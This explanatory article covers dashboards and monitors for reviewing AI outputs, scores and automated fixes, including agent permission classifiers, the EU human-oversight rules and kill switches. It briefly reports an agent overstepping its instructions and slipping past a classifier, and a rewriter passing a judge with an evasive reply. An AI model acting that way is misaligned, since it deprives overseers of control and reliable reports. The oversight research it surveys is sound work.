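# Dashboards for reviewing AI outputs, their assessment scores and suggested fixes

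## What an assessment dashboard shows and what its reader must decide

An assessment dashboard is a screen on which a person, the reviewer, checks the work of an AI system and decides what happens next. It shows an output, such as a reply to a customer or a piece of code, next to a score or comment on its quality. Some dashboards also suggest how to handle a problem, for instance by rewriting the output or blocking it. Designers and researchers disagree about whether reviewers understand the scores, whether the layout changes which errors they find, and whether showing them a conclusion or ready-made fix improves their decisions or only makes them more likely to agree with it.

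### The three parts

The artifact is the output under review, produced by the system that the reviewer is checking. It can be a two-line reply, a long document, code, or a completed run by an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps). An agent's run usually comes with a trace, a record of its steps that includes the agent's stated reasons, actions and screenshots.

An assessment result is a score, grade, label or written finding about an artifact, or about the model behind it. It can come from a rule, an LLM judge or a person. A rule is ordinary software that can check, say, whether a reply contains an order number, and it always returns the same answer for the same input. An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria, such as "the reply agrees with the refund policy". Human grading is slower and more expensive. Reviewers should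 consider the source when they read a score, because a 4 out of 10 from a rule that counts missing fields is a tally, while a 4 from an LLM judge is closer to an opinion.

A remediation step is an action proposed in response to an assessment result. It may come from a template, so that every reply failing a privacy check, for example, gets the same instruction to block it and notify the privacy team. A model may instead write a fix for the specific case, such as a corrected paragraph or a code change. A generated fix can suit the case better than a template, but it can also introduce errors that the original output did not have.

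Risk-management advice commonly pairs a limit with a response. In *Measure*, part of the playbook for its AI risk framework, which it is now revising, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tells organisations to define acceptable limits for a system's performance and to include "course correction suggestions" for when the system goes beyond them. An assessment dashboard applies the same pairing to single artifacts rather than whole systems.

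### An invented record

The record below is invented for illustration. A customer bought a jacket from an online shop 40 days ago and wants the money back. The shop gives refunds for 30 days and store credit for 60. A customer-service model drafts an answer, and an LLM judge scores the draft out of 10 on three criteria. The dashboard flags an artifact if it scores below the threshold of 7.

| Part of the record | Content (invented) | Where it comes from |
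|---|---|---|
| Artifact | "Sorry the jacket didn't work out. Send it back with the attached label and we'll refund you in full." | Customer-service model |
| Score for tone | 9 | LLM judge |
| Score for completeness | 8 | LLM judge |
| Score for agreement with policy | 4 (below the threshold) | LLM judge |
| Reason for the low score | "Offers a refund after the 30-day period has ended." | LLM judge |
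| Proposed rewrite | "Sorry the jacket didn't work out. The refund period has ended, but we can give you store credit for the full price." | Generating model |
| Choices | Accept, edit, reject, escalate | Reviewer |

Editing means changing the wording before anything is sent. Rejecting means sending nothing and having someone write a new answer, and escalating means passing the case to someone with more knowledge or authority. "Accept" is ambiguous on this kind of dashboard because the reviewer could be accepting the original reply or the rewrite. These are opposite decisions about the original reply, so researchers who report an "acceptance rate" have to specify which one they counted.

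The three scores also show why aggregation, the rule that turns many scores into one, matters. The average of 9, 8 and 4 is 7, which is not below the threshold, so a dashboard that averages would not flag the reply, while one that uses the worst score would. A reviewer who sees only the combined number cannot tell that the reply did well on manners and completeness but failed seriously on policy.

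If the customer had instead written that the zip broke, and the shop refunded faulty goods for a full year, the original reply would be correct. The judge's verdict (its conclusion about the artifact, as distinct from the evidence for it) would be wrong, and the rewrite would deny the customer a refund that the shop owes. The reviewer couldn't tell this from the scores, the reason or the rewrite, and would have to read the customer's message and the policy to find out.

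### Who reads the screen

The reviewer of that reply considers one customer. A developer reviews hundreds of such records to decide whether to change the model, its instructions or the threshold. A risk officer decides whether the system should be in use at all. NIST's *Manage*, another part of the playbook, describes this as determining whether development or deployment should proceed, and it lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. A single mistaken refund hardly matters to the risk officer's decision, though a steady rate of them might.

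Someone who has delegated a task to an agent has one run to judge, often a long one, and must decide whether the agent did what they wanted and whether to let its actions stand. Members of the public mostly see no artifacts, only published scores for a model or product, which they use to decide whether to use it, trust it or object to it. At a National Academies workshop, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that people must usually decide quickly, without deep expertise in everything they are evaluating, and that they compare numbers whose context is often missing (*Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025). Her warning applies to most of these readers.

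*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides human oversight by role. In real-time oversight, a person halts, changes or overrides single outputs. Systemic oversight involves watching results in aggregate and retraining or redesigning the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

Their hiring example shows why one screen rarely serves everyone. An AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 percent fit. The hiring manager has a warning tool that reports audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant. A technician has a dashboard of benchmarks and fairness measures across groups of applicants, and compliance officers assess whether the problems that reach them are fairness problems. Poor audio could explain one applicant's low score, and the manager is the person placed to notice it. A pattern of low scores for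 applicants whose first language is not English would show up only in the technician's totals. (In this example the fit score is itself the artifact, because it is what the system under review produces. An assessment result would be a finding about that score, such as a warning that the transcript behind it is unreliable.)

### Four outcomes of a review

To measure how well a reviewer does, researchers need to know whether each artifact was good and whether the reviewer accepted it. Accepting here means letting the artifact through unchanged, so editing, rejecting and escalating all count as not accepting.

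| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good artifact** | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| **Bad artifact** | Missed error | Correct rejection |

Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. Psychologists have long used this kind of table for such tasks. To fill it in, somebody must establish, independently of the reviewer and the dashboard's score, whether each artifact was good.

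Accuracy is the share of all decisions that fall in the two correct cells:

accuracy = (correct acceptances + correct rejections) / all decisions

The miss rate looks only at the bad artifacts:

miss rate = missed errors / (missed errors + correct rejections)

When most artifacts are good, a reviewer can have high accuracy and still miss most of the bad ones. Suppose 20 of 200 replies are bad. A reviewer who accepts everything makes 180 correct decisions, so the accuracy is 90 percent and the miss rate is 100 percent. A second reviewer catches 15 of the 20 bad replies and wrongly rejects 15 good ones. This reviewer's accuracy is also 90 percent, but the miss rate is 25 percent. Which reviewer a company would prefer depends on how much harm a bad reply does compared with a needless rejection, but accuracy gives both errors the same weight.

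Overreliance means accepting a machine's output, verdict or proposed fix when it is wrong. On a plain screen that shows only the artifact, overreliance and missed errors are the same thing, but on a full dashboard they differ. In the broken-zip version of the invented record, a reviewer who trusts the judge and rejects the good reply has over-relied on the verdict, and the table counts the result as a false alarm. If the reviewer then sends the rewrite, they have over-relied on the fix as well. The table does not show cases where the judge correctly flags a bad reply and the reviewer correctly rejects it, but the replacement contains a new mistake. The review of the original counts as a success even though the customer still gets a bad answer. A study of remediation steps therefore has to check the text that is finally sent.

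Some errors are hard to spot on any screen, so a high miss rate alone does not show that the dashboard caused the misses. Testing whether a displayed score or suggested fix caused them requires a comparison group that reviews the same outputs without it.

Speed, satisfaction and confidence don't measure whether a reviewer's decisions are right. The reviewer who accepts all 200 replies will probably be the fastest. A tool that makes hard cases feel easy could score well on satisfaction whether or not the decisions are right. Confidence is a reviewer's own estimate of being correct, so it is informative only when a researcher compares it with the answer key. A reviewer who is 95 percent sure but right 70 percent of the time is overconfident, and a satisfaction survey won't reveal that. Gaube and colleagues also warn of workplace productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs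 quickly instead of examining them.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software for sorting CVs, credit scoring and exam scoring, and the shop's refund replies don't resemble any of these.

Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have done their work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies these as the rules on matters such as risk management, data governance,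 record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
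- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

Two of these points apply directly to dashboards. The requirement of correct interpretation concerns what the reader understands, so displaying a score is not enough if readers misunderstand it. But the article sets no test of understanding and no maximum miss rate. The duty on automation bias is weaker still, because it concerns only awareness, and a reviewer who knows about the bias can still accept a wrong verdict.

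The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, available on the EU's official database EUR-Lex, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. Lawmakers cited delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

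### Oversight technology, personnel and failure modes

*Keeping an Eye on AI* is partly a response to Article 14 and tries to specify what the law leaves open. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. They distinguish a task layer, where the AI system does its work, from an oversight layer around it, and they provide a template for documenting both.

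The framework classes dashboards as oversight technology, along with warning systems and audit logs, and treats this technology as optional. If an organisation uses it, the template calls for a description of what each tool does, what signals it sends and how it can fail. The template also covers the oversight personnel's skills, responsibilities, goals and authority, for example whether they may halt the system.

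Failures can start with the AI system, the oversight tool or the people using it. In the hiring example, the AI system fails when bad audio garbles the transcript. The oversight tool can fail separately. A dashboard may show delayed data, and in the team's example of automated insulin delivery, a warning may never arrive because of a lost signal or a flat battery. People fail through alarm fatigue, overwork or confusion about who is responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn most strongly against making a person responsible for preventing harm without giving that person the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

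They also set out preconditions for successful oversight, which the invented record can illustrate. Monitoring requires that the right information is available and that the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. If the screen leaves out the customer's message, even a careful reviewer can't learn about the broken zip. If the screen shows only the average, the 4 for policy is easy to miss. A reviewer who sees the 4 may still mistake a model's opinion for a measured fact. Intervention then requires that the reviewer is able to act and that the action is feasible. Someone with no authority to approve refunds can only escalate, and someone with 300 replies to clear before lunch may not have time to do that.

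Support for the framework is conceptual, as the team ran no experiment on whether using it helps overseers catch more errors. When the team filled in the framework's template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, it identified potential problems. In the hiring case, for example, two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The team also expects real-time review like that in the invented record to become infeasible for some systems in which many AI agents interact, and suggests that those systems may need guardrails before deployment.

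## The case for putting outputs, scores and fixes on one screen

The case for a full assessment dashboard rests on the claims that nobody can check a score without seeing the output that was scored, and that organisations often ignore a finding that comes without a next step.

The claim about scores rests mostly on logic. A reviewer who sees only the policy score of 4 in the shop's refund case has nothing to check it against. As with the broken zip, even the reply and the judge's reason may not be enough, so a screen that lets reviewers check scores must also show, or at least link to, the material the judge should have considered.

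One argument for showing fixes alongside scores is that it gives someone a next step when results are bad. A report that the average policy score fell to 6.1 doesn't give any particular person a task. If the report also includes a proposed change and a way to assign it, someone has to accept, alter or reject the change, and any rejection is recorded.

Vendors also argue that a single screen saves effort. In the documentation for its Responsible AI dashboard, Microsoft says that data scientists who use separate tools must move data between them and have trouble comparing metrics and sharing results. It also tells security staff that gathering risk information by hand from several products delays decisions and leaves gaps. Both arguments are plausible, but Microsoft sells such products and gives no figures for the time lost.

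### The results-actionability gap

The main evidence that findings go unused comes from *Results-Actionability Gap*, which van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues presented in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Participants included researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketing staff, at organisations ranging from fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. Most built on existing models rather than training their own. Their products included in-car voice assistants, legal document analysis and a system that transcribes clinical conversations.

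These people did plenty of evaluation. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts and 13 ran automated tests. Twelve started with "vibe checks", in which they tried the system informally to see whether its outputs seemed right. But 17 of the 19 struggled to turn their evaluation results into concrete improvements, a problem the team calls the results-actionability gap. This was the most common difficulty. Among the other difficulties, 13 had trouble defining what to measure and ten had trouble agreeing on what the evaluation was for. Some of the same people also described methods that worked for them, so the figure of 17 does not mean that 17 products never improved.

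Van der Maden and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. One is that results are often too vague to act on. One participant's team had tested a chatbot with a young Black woman, who found it patronising, though the team had not. Her complaint was valid, but the team could not tell from it whether to change the tone set in the prompt (the model's instructions), the persona, the length of the replies or the flow of the conversation.

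The other cause is that even a precise result can be hard to trace to its source. A typical product combines a prompt, a model, settings that control how random the model's wording is, and a retrieval step that looks up documents for the model to use. Any one of these, or two together, could produce a bad score. A designer of municipal services software described getting 4.6 out of ten and being unable to improve the score without knowing the reason for it. A data scientist who works on law enforcement tools asked, "Which dials do I change?" A low score for an LLM product has no standard response, whereas an alert in an older machine learning system often did. For example, if monitoring showed that the incoming data had changed, developers retrained the model on newer data.

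Groundedness measures whether the documents a chatbot retrieved support its answer. One participant in the study, who worked at a large company, asked her colleagues what they would do if the groundedness score came out at 0.5. The developers did not want to answer, and the best response she got was that they would monitor trends. Nobody replied when she asked whether bad scores would lead the company to withdraw the product.

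Even proof that the retrieval step was at fault would not have settled whether 0.5 was acceptable or who had the authority to withdraw the product. NIST recommends pairing a limit with a response, which the company had not done. The measure was also a compromise, since the same participant said her colleagues had settled on groundedness as the option they rejected least. A dashboard can mark 0.7 as the limit and show "withdraw" as the response to a lower score, but people with authority have to agree on both beforehand.

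Late findings are also easy to ignore. One data scientist said that when they pointed out problems near the end of development, colleagues launched the product anyway and promised to deal with the problems later. The problems then stayed in the product because nobody wanted to pay to fix them.

The interviews also support showing outputs with their scores. A participant who works on legal research said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are of little use when an answer can go wrong in many specific ways. The developer of an educational platform found an LLM judge most useful when it picked out weak passages, and he made the final decision himself. In tests of a car's voice assistant, engineers sometimes saw a bug in behavior that delighted the user, and nobody could have discovered that disagreement from a score alone.

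But van der Maden and colleagues did not test a combined dashboard, and the remedies they propose are mostly changes in how teams work. They suggest that developers write down how each component is most likely to fail, how to detect that failure and what to adjust. They also recommend keeping shared notes on why outputs fail and changing one variable at a time. One participant already linked every test to a written product requirement, so a failed test immediately showed which requirement the product had not met. The researchers stress that these remedies need no new tools. Another participant said that learning new evaluation platforms is often not worth the effort, which is a reason not to assume that another screen will help.

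The study relied on people's accounts of their own work and had no comparison group. It also recruited through professional networks, which may have favoured people who already cared about evaluation. It is good evidence that teams struggle to turn scores into decisions, but much weaker evidence that suggesting a next step would help.

### Generated fixes and root causes

When a model writes a fix for each bad output, the reviewer may no longer need to trace which component failed, depending on what the fix changes.

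Suppose the shop's model promised the refund because its retrieval step fetched last year's policy, which allowed 60 days. Rewriting the reply gives this customer the right answer, but the retrieval step still fetches the old policy, so the next reply about a 40-day-old jacket will need the same correction. If the dashboard records only the score of the final text, its charts will show good scores while the fault remains. The cause may also become harder to find, because no low scores will prompt anyone to look for it. This matters most where the system rewrites automatically and nobody reads the first draft.

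A dashboard can avoid much of this by keeping the original scores and grouping the rewrites by reason. If forty rewrites in a week were grouped under "offers a refund after the deadline", developers would have a good reason to check the policy documents.

A generated fix can also target a component. The model might propose replacing the outdated documents or rewording the prompt. Such a proposal is a guess about the cause, and developers can test it by making only that change and rerunning the same cases. When there are several possible causes and no obvious place to start, even a mediocre guess could save time.

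Testing one change at a time can miss changes that only help together, though. The data scientist who complained about late findings also described failures caused by six components in combination. If a score rises only when developers change both the prompt and the retrieval settings, each change will look useless alone, and a team that keeps only the changes that help will discard both. Six components with two settings each give 64 combinations. A team could try them all with a reliable automatic score, but probably not if it depends on experts to grade the outputs.

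Rewriting a single output hides the problem of tracing an error to its source, unless somebody also studies the pattern of rewrites. A proposed change to a component can help trace the error if somebody tests the change.

### Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard

Microsoft introduced its Responsible AI dashboard in December 2021, according to *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning* (Minsoo, 2022). It is older than most LLM products, and the version in Microsoft's Azure cloud service works with models that predict a number or a category from a table of data, such as a list of loan applicants. The outputs it shows are therefore predictions rather than pieces of writing, and it displays up to 5,000 data points. Microsoft divides the work of improving a model into identifying errors, diagnosing their causes and mitigating them. Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard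 in Azure Machine Learning studio* explains each control.

**Error tree.** The tree shows where the model's mistakes cluster. The software trains a small decision tree on those mistakes, and each branch adds a filter, such as income below a certain level. For every resulting group, the screen gives two figures:

error rate = errors in the group / people in the group

error coverage = errors in the group / all errors in the dataset

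In an invented example, a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 loan decisions. A group of 200 applicants with 60 of the errors has an error rate of 30 percent and an error coverage of 60 percent. A group of five applicants with four errors has an error rate of 80 percent but a coverage of only 4 percent. A developer who wants to remove as many errors as possible would start with the larger group, although the model performs far worse for the smaller one. The tree shows both figures, so the reader can decide which group to start with.

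The heat map view arranges errors in a grid by one or two features, such as age and income, and uses darker red where failures are more concentrated. The reader can save any cell as a group and examine it in most of the other views, but the heat map includes no suggested actions.

For its fairness metrics, the dashboard compares the model's performance across groups, for instance by sex or age, and reports the largest difference between any two. If the model approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another, the difference is 15 percentage points. The reader has to judge whether that is unfair and what to do about it. An adjacent view of the data can show whether the dataset contains too few people from one group, which is one possible cause.

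The explanation charts rank the features that most influenced the model, either overall or for up to five chosen predictions. Another chart shows how a prediction changes as one feature varies. A developer might learn from these charts that a lending model relies heavily on postcodes, but would have to work out the fix alone.

A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have produced a different prediction. In Microsoft's example, Taylor was refused a loan but would have got it with $10,000 more in annual income and two fewer credit cards. This is advice for Taylor rather than a fix for the model. If the model was wrong to refuse the loan, Taylor would be adapting to its mistake. Counterfactuals can also help a developer find faults in the model, because a decision that flips after an irrelevant change is a sign of one.

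**Causal analysis.** This component uses historical data to estimate how a change would affect a real-world outcome rather than the model's prediction. Its treatment policy tab is the only part of the dashboard that explicitly recommends an action. In Microsoft's example, the recommendation for 658 people who do not work for Snapchat or program in JavaScript is to contribute to more GitHub projects. Again, the advice is about the people in the data and does not repair the model. It also depends on past records, in which people who contribute to many projects may differ from others in ways the data does not capture.

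Microsoft directs readers who want to repair the model itself to standalone tools such as Fairlearn, which offers methods for reducing unfairness. The dashboard therefore works well for identifying and diagnosing problems but leaves most of the mitigation to other software. Microsoft built it partly so that data scientists wouldn't have to move between tools, but they still have to when they want to fix the model.

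The dashboard can also export its findings as a PDF scorecard for people who won't open the dashboard itself. According to Microsoft's *Share Responsible AI insights using the Responsible AI scorecard (preview)*, a product manager can give the data scientists target values, such as a maximum error rate, and ask for a scorecard that compares the model with those targets. Microsoft's *Use Responsible AI scorecard (preview) in Azure Machine Learning* shows that the PDF also includes the groups for which the model performs best and worst, its most influential features and its fairness results.

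The targets give each score a meaning that the groundedness score of 0.5 lacked. But the PDF summarises performance without proposing fixes, so its readers must decide whether a missed target should stop the launch. Microsoft presents the scorecard as a way for data scientists to build trust and gain approval for deployment, so readers should also bear in mind that the people who prepared it are the ones asking for approval. The feature is still a preview, and Microsoft does not recommend it for production workloads.

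### Governance consoles and a patented grading screen

Governance consoles cover all the AI systems in an organisation, and their main readers are security chiefs, risk officers and compliance staff. The vendors' documentation describes what the consoles do, but it is not evidence that they improve decisions. The table compares two of these consoles with a patented interface for grading models.

| | What it assesses | Assessment results | Next step |
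|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Security Dashboard for AI | An organisation's agents, models and AI applications | Risk summaries and trends | Recommendations to delegate, and links to other products for repairs |
| ServiceNow's AI Control Tower | AI systems, models and datasets | Risk classes, compliance percentages and a risk heat map | Issues that need attention, and containment of agents |
| Patented grading interface | A pretrained model in its intended uses | A grade for each area of use | None in the patent's abstract |

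Microsoft made its Security Dashboard for AI generally available on 13 February 2026 (Lowe, 2026, *Security Dashboard for AI*). It combines information from Microsoft's Entra (identity and access control), Defender (threat detection) and Purview (data protection). Lowe cites Microsoft research in which 86 percent of leaders preferred integrated platforms to separate tools. Like satisfaction, that preference does not show whether integrated platforms improve their decisions.

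The delegation feature addresses one part of the results-actionability gap by giving a finding an owner. In Microsoft's description, a user selects a recommendation, assigns it to a person or group and notifies them through Outlook or Teams. However, some roles can delegate a recommendation but cannot see its status, so the person who assigned it may not know whether anyone has completed it. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the advice, because the recommendations assess how fully an organisation has adopted Microsoft's own security features.

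The reader has to leave the console for many details. Inspecting an agent's activity involving sensitive information means opening an activity explorer in Purview, and repairs often have to be made in Defender or Purview. The console also depends on those products for its data. In a comment under Lowe's announcement, a user reported that the AI risk area was still empty after two weeks of testing, though one comment does not establish a widespread fault. The panel did show a "no data" message, so a reader would not mistake missing information for an absence of risk.

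ServiceNow's *Risk and compliance tab in AI Control Tower* (2025) describes a more administrative view, with charts that sort AI systems, models and datasets into risk classes from low to unacceptable, and percentages that show compliance with the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework. The NIST scores come from attestations, which are statements that a required control is in place, so they could be high even if the AI often gives customers wrong answers.

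Other parts of the product deal more directly with outputs. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* list metrics that track possible breaches of security and content policies in model and agent outputs. The *Combined AI Control Tower release notes for upgrades from Xanadu to Australia* describe an Evaluation tab for the quality of conversations with virtual agents. A Health tab covers the guardrails against offensive content and prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions).

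More recent release notes from ServiceNow mention agent containment on a Security tab. Fortune (2026) described a stage demonstration of a "kill switch" in which one button revoked an agent's permissions, traced its actions across every system it had touched and opened a high-priority security incident. This counts as remediation, but it is blunt because it stops further harm without correcting anything the agent has already done. The tracing may be as valuable as the shutdown, because it gathers the evidence a person needs to decide what to undo and whether the agent should run again.

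The patented interface in *End-to-end measurement, grading and evaluation of pretrained artificial intelligence models* (Cameron, Rao and colleagues, 2024) grades a model for the areas in which an organisation plans to use it. The system matches those areas with guidelines that set limits on the model's behaviour, derives assessments and benchmarks from the guidelines, tests the model and displays the grades. Patent Leaderboard (2025) lists the invention as US patent 12223063, granted on 11 February 2025. A bank could use such a screen to learn that a model is good enough to summarise meetings but not to advise customers, a difference that one overall grade would hide. The process described in the abstract ends with the grades, so the bank would still have to decide whether to restrict the model, improve it or choose another.

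### What overseers asked for

Most of these products reflect what their makers think reviewers need. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people who had just tried to oversee an AI system what they needed. They ran workshops with four groups of three people, two groups from computer science and two from psychology. All 12 participants had graded students' work before.

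Participants had 20 minutes to check the grades that OpenAI's o4-mini had given to 82 answers, 41 for each of two exercises. That left about 15 seconds per answer. They received the answers and the AI's points on paper, together with a sample solution. In a second session, each group designed a paper mock-up of its ideal interface.

Participants could see the test answers, the scores and a standard for comparison together, and all four groups began by regrading the tests themselves. They later judged this inefficient and often found it frustrating. One psychologist said that the layout of the answers had drawn them back into old grading habits, even though they knew their job was oversight. Having the right material together let participants check the grading, but it did not show them which answers to check or how thoroughly.

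They wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with other people or with the AI. Every group designed ways to sort or filter the answers. Some wanted to begin with the grades the AI was least confident about, and others with students just below the pass mark, where an error could do the most harm. The groups also added explanations, highlighted passages and progress bars. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues, and another added a dancing penguin to make the AI better company. Faas and colleagues warn that such human-like features could encourage bias and overreliance.

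The requests about fixes are harder to reconcile with a single screen. Two groups deliberately left out an accept or reject choice for each test and provided only a button to finish the whole task. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Some participants also removed the option to change grades directly, because it tempted them to take over the grading. One group proposed asking the AI to grade again with new instructions, which can correct the cause of a wrong grade. If the grading scheme undervalues a correct method, revising the scheme can help every student who used that method, while editing a grade helps only one student.

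The groups may not have considered that, without an accept button, the record no longer shows whether a reviewer who left a grade unchanged checked it and agreed or never read it. An organisation that wants to measure missed errors would need another way to tell these apart, such as a log of the answers that the reviewer opened.

The workshops show what people want after a short first attempt, but nobody tested whether the paper designs help reviewers catch more errors. Some requests also rest on guesses about the AI. Participants gave priority to tests with zero or full marks because they expected the AI to be less reliable there. If its mistakes are mostly in tests with middling grades, a screen that puts the extremes first would steer reviewers away from those mistakes.

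## The case for automatic repair, with people reviewing the exceptions

Reviewers had about 15 seconds per answer in the grading workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, and people reviewing a busy AI system's outputs can have even less. If the online shop's model drafts 5,000 replies a day and a careful check takes two minutes, checking them all would take about 167 hours. That is a day's work for 21 people, who might as well write the replies themselves.

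Programmers report the same problem. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code the agents write (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

The proposed answer is exception review, in which machines handle most cases and people see only those that a machine flags or scores with low confidence. In the fullest version, software scores every output, rewrites those below the threshold, scores the rewrites and sends a person only those that still fail. This also avoids the results-actionability gap, because no one has to work out what a low score calls for before the output is repaired.

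Some coding tools already treat an agent's actions this way. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a second agent can approve it if the risk is low, while higher-risk requests can still stop for the user. OpenAI also automatically reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code). Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar "auto mode", in which a classifier checks risky actions before they run. If the classifier blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

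### What approval rates show

Anthropic justifies auto mode partly by how rarely users refuse a request. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which infers that many users approve prompts reflexively.

The approval rate alone can't establish that, because it also depends on how many requests deserve approval:

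approval rate = (share of requests that are safe × share of safe requests approved) + (share that are dangerous × share of dangerous requests approved)

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers have stopped paying attention. If 98 percent of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 98 percent and a reviewer who never looks approves 100 percent. A rate of 97 percent is lower than both. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer approved 99.1 percent of the requests to leave the sandbox in a sample of internal traffic, and fatigue can't explain that rate because the reviewer is software.

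Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything they are shown. But a plan gives users much more to disagree with than a routine command does. The 97 percent also excludes requests that users never see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands.

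*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. Some prompts also omit information that careful readers need. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an agent asks to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show the code inside the script, which could do anything.

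A rising approval rate is also hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Approvals rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of their review histories to 36.8 percent in the second. (Reviewers on GitHub can also comment without deciding, so these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's.) Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

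Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, because they would expect reviewers with justified trust to keep inspecting as closely as before. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The team did not measure code quality directly and acknowledges that if the agents improved, the extra approvals may have been reasonable.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who stops it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

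The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, so this kind of human check contributed almost nothing. This result is stronger evidence for having people review only the exceptions than any approval rate is.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, though, with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic makes the product that won. In its account of the experiment, Anthropic doesn't say how often either side refused harmless commands. In an earlier test on real actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

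Careful review of the finished code does not fill this gap. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving any sign in the code it delivers.

### How RAIL Guard repairs an output

A permission check only has to allow or block an action, but a repair system has to produce something better. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested such a system in a paper from July 2026. It works in a loop:

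1. The system scores an output from 0 to 10 on each of eight dimensions: fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact (roughly, how helpful it is). In its more thorough mode, an LLM judge also explains the problems and suggests improvements for each dimension.
2. If the overall score is below a threshold, which was 7 in the experiment, the system sends the output for repair.
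3. A model rewrites the output using the feedback on each dimension.
4. The system scores the rewrite and, if it still fails, tries again, up to three times in the experiment. It keeps a history of the attempts for later audits.

The rewriter can be a dedicated model tuned for safety, or the model that wrote the original, which the researchers call self-repair.

The team gave 1,200 prompts on healthcare, finance, law, education, customer support and programming to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They excluded some outputs, mostly because one model returned empty or malformed answers in two of these areas. Of the 4,276 outputs that remained, 426 failed. The team put all 426 through both kinds of repair, and also through plain retries, in which the original model tried again without feedback. GPT-5.2, acting as a separate LLM judge, rated usefulness from 1 to 5, and the original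 outputs averaged 4.70.

| Method | Passed | Still failing, of 426 | Average usefulness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retries | 49.1% | 217 | 4.74 |
| Self-repair | 60.3% | 169 | 4.78 |
| Dedicated model | 96.9% | 13 | 3.65 |

The third column matters most for exception review because it shows how many cases a person would have to read. The dedicated model cuts that number from 426 to 13, but its rewrites are much less useful. For example, a cautious rewriter could get the shop's refund reply past a judge by telling the customer to consult the returns policy, which breaks no rule but doesn't answer the customer's question.

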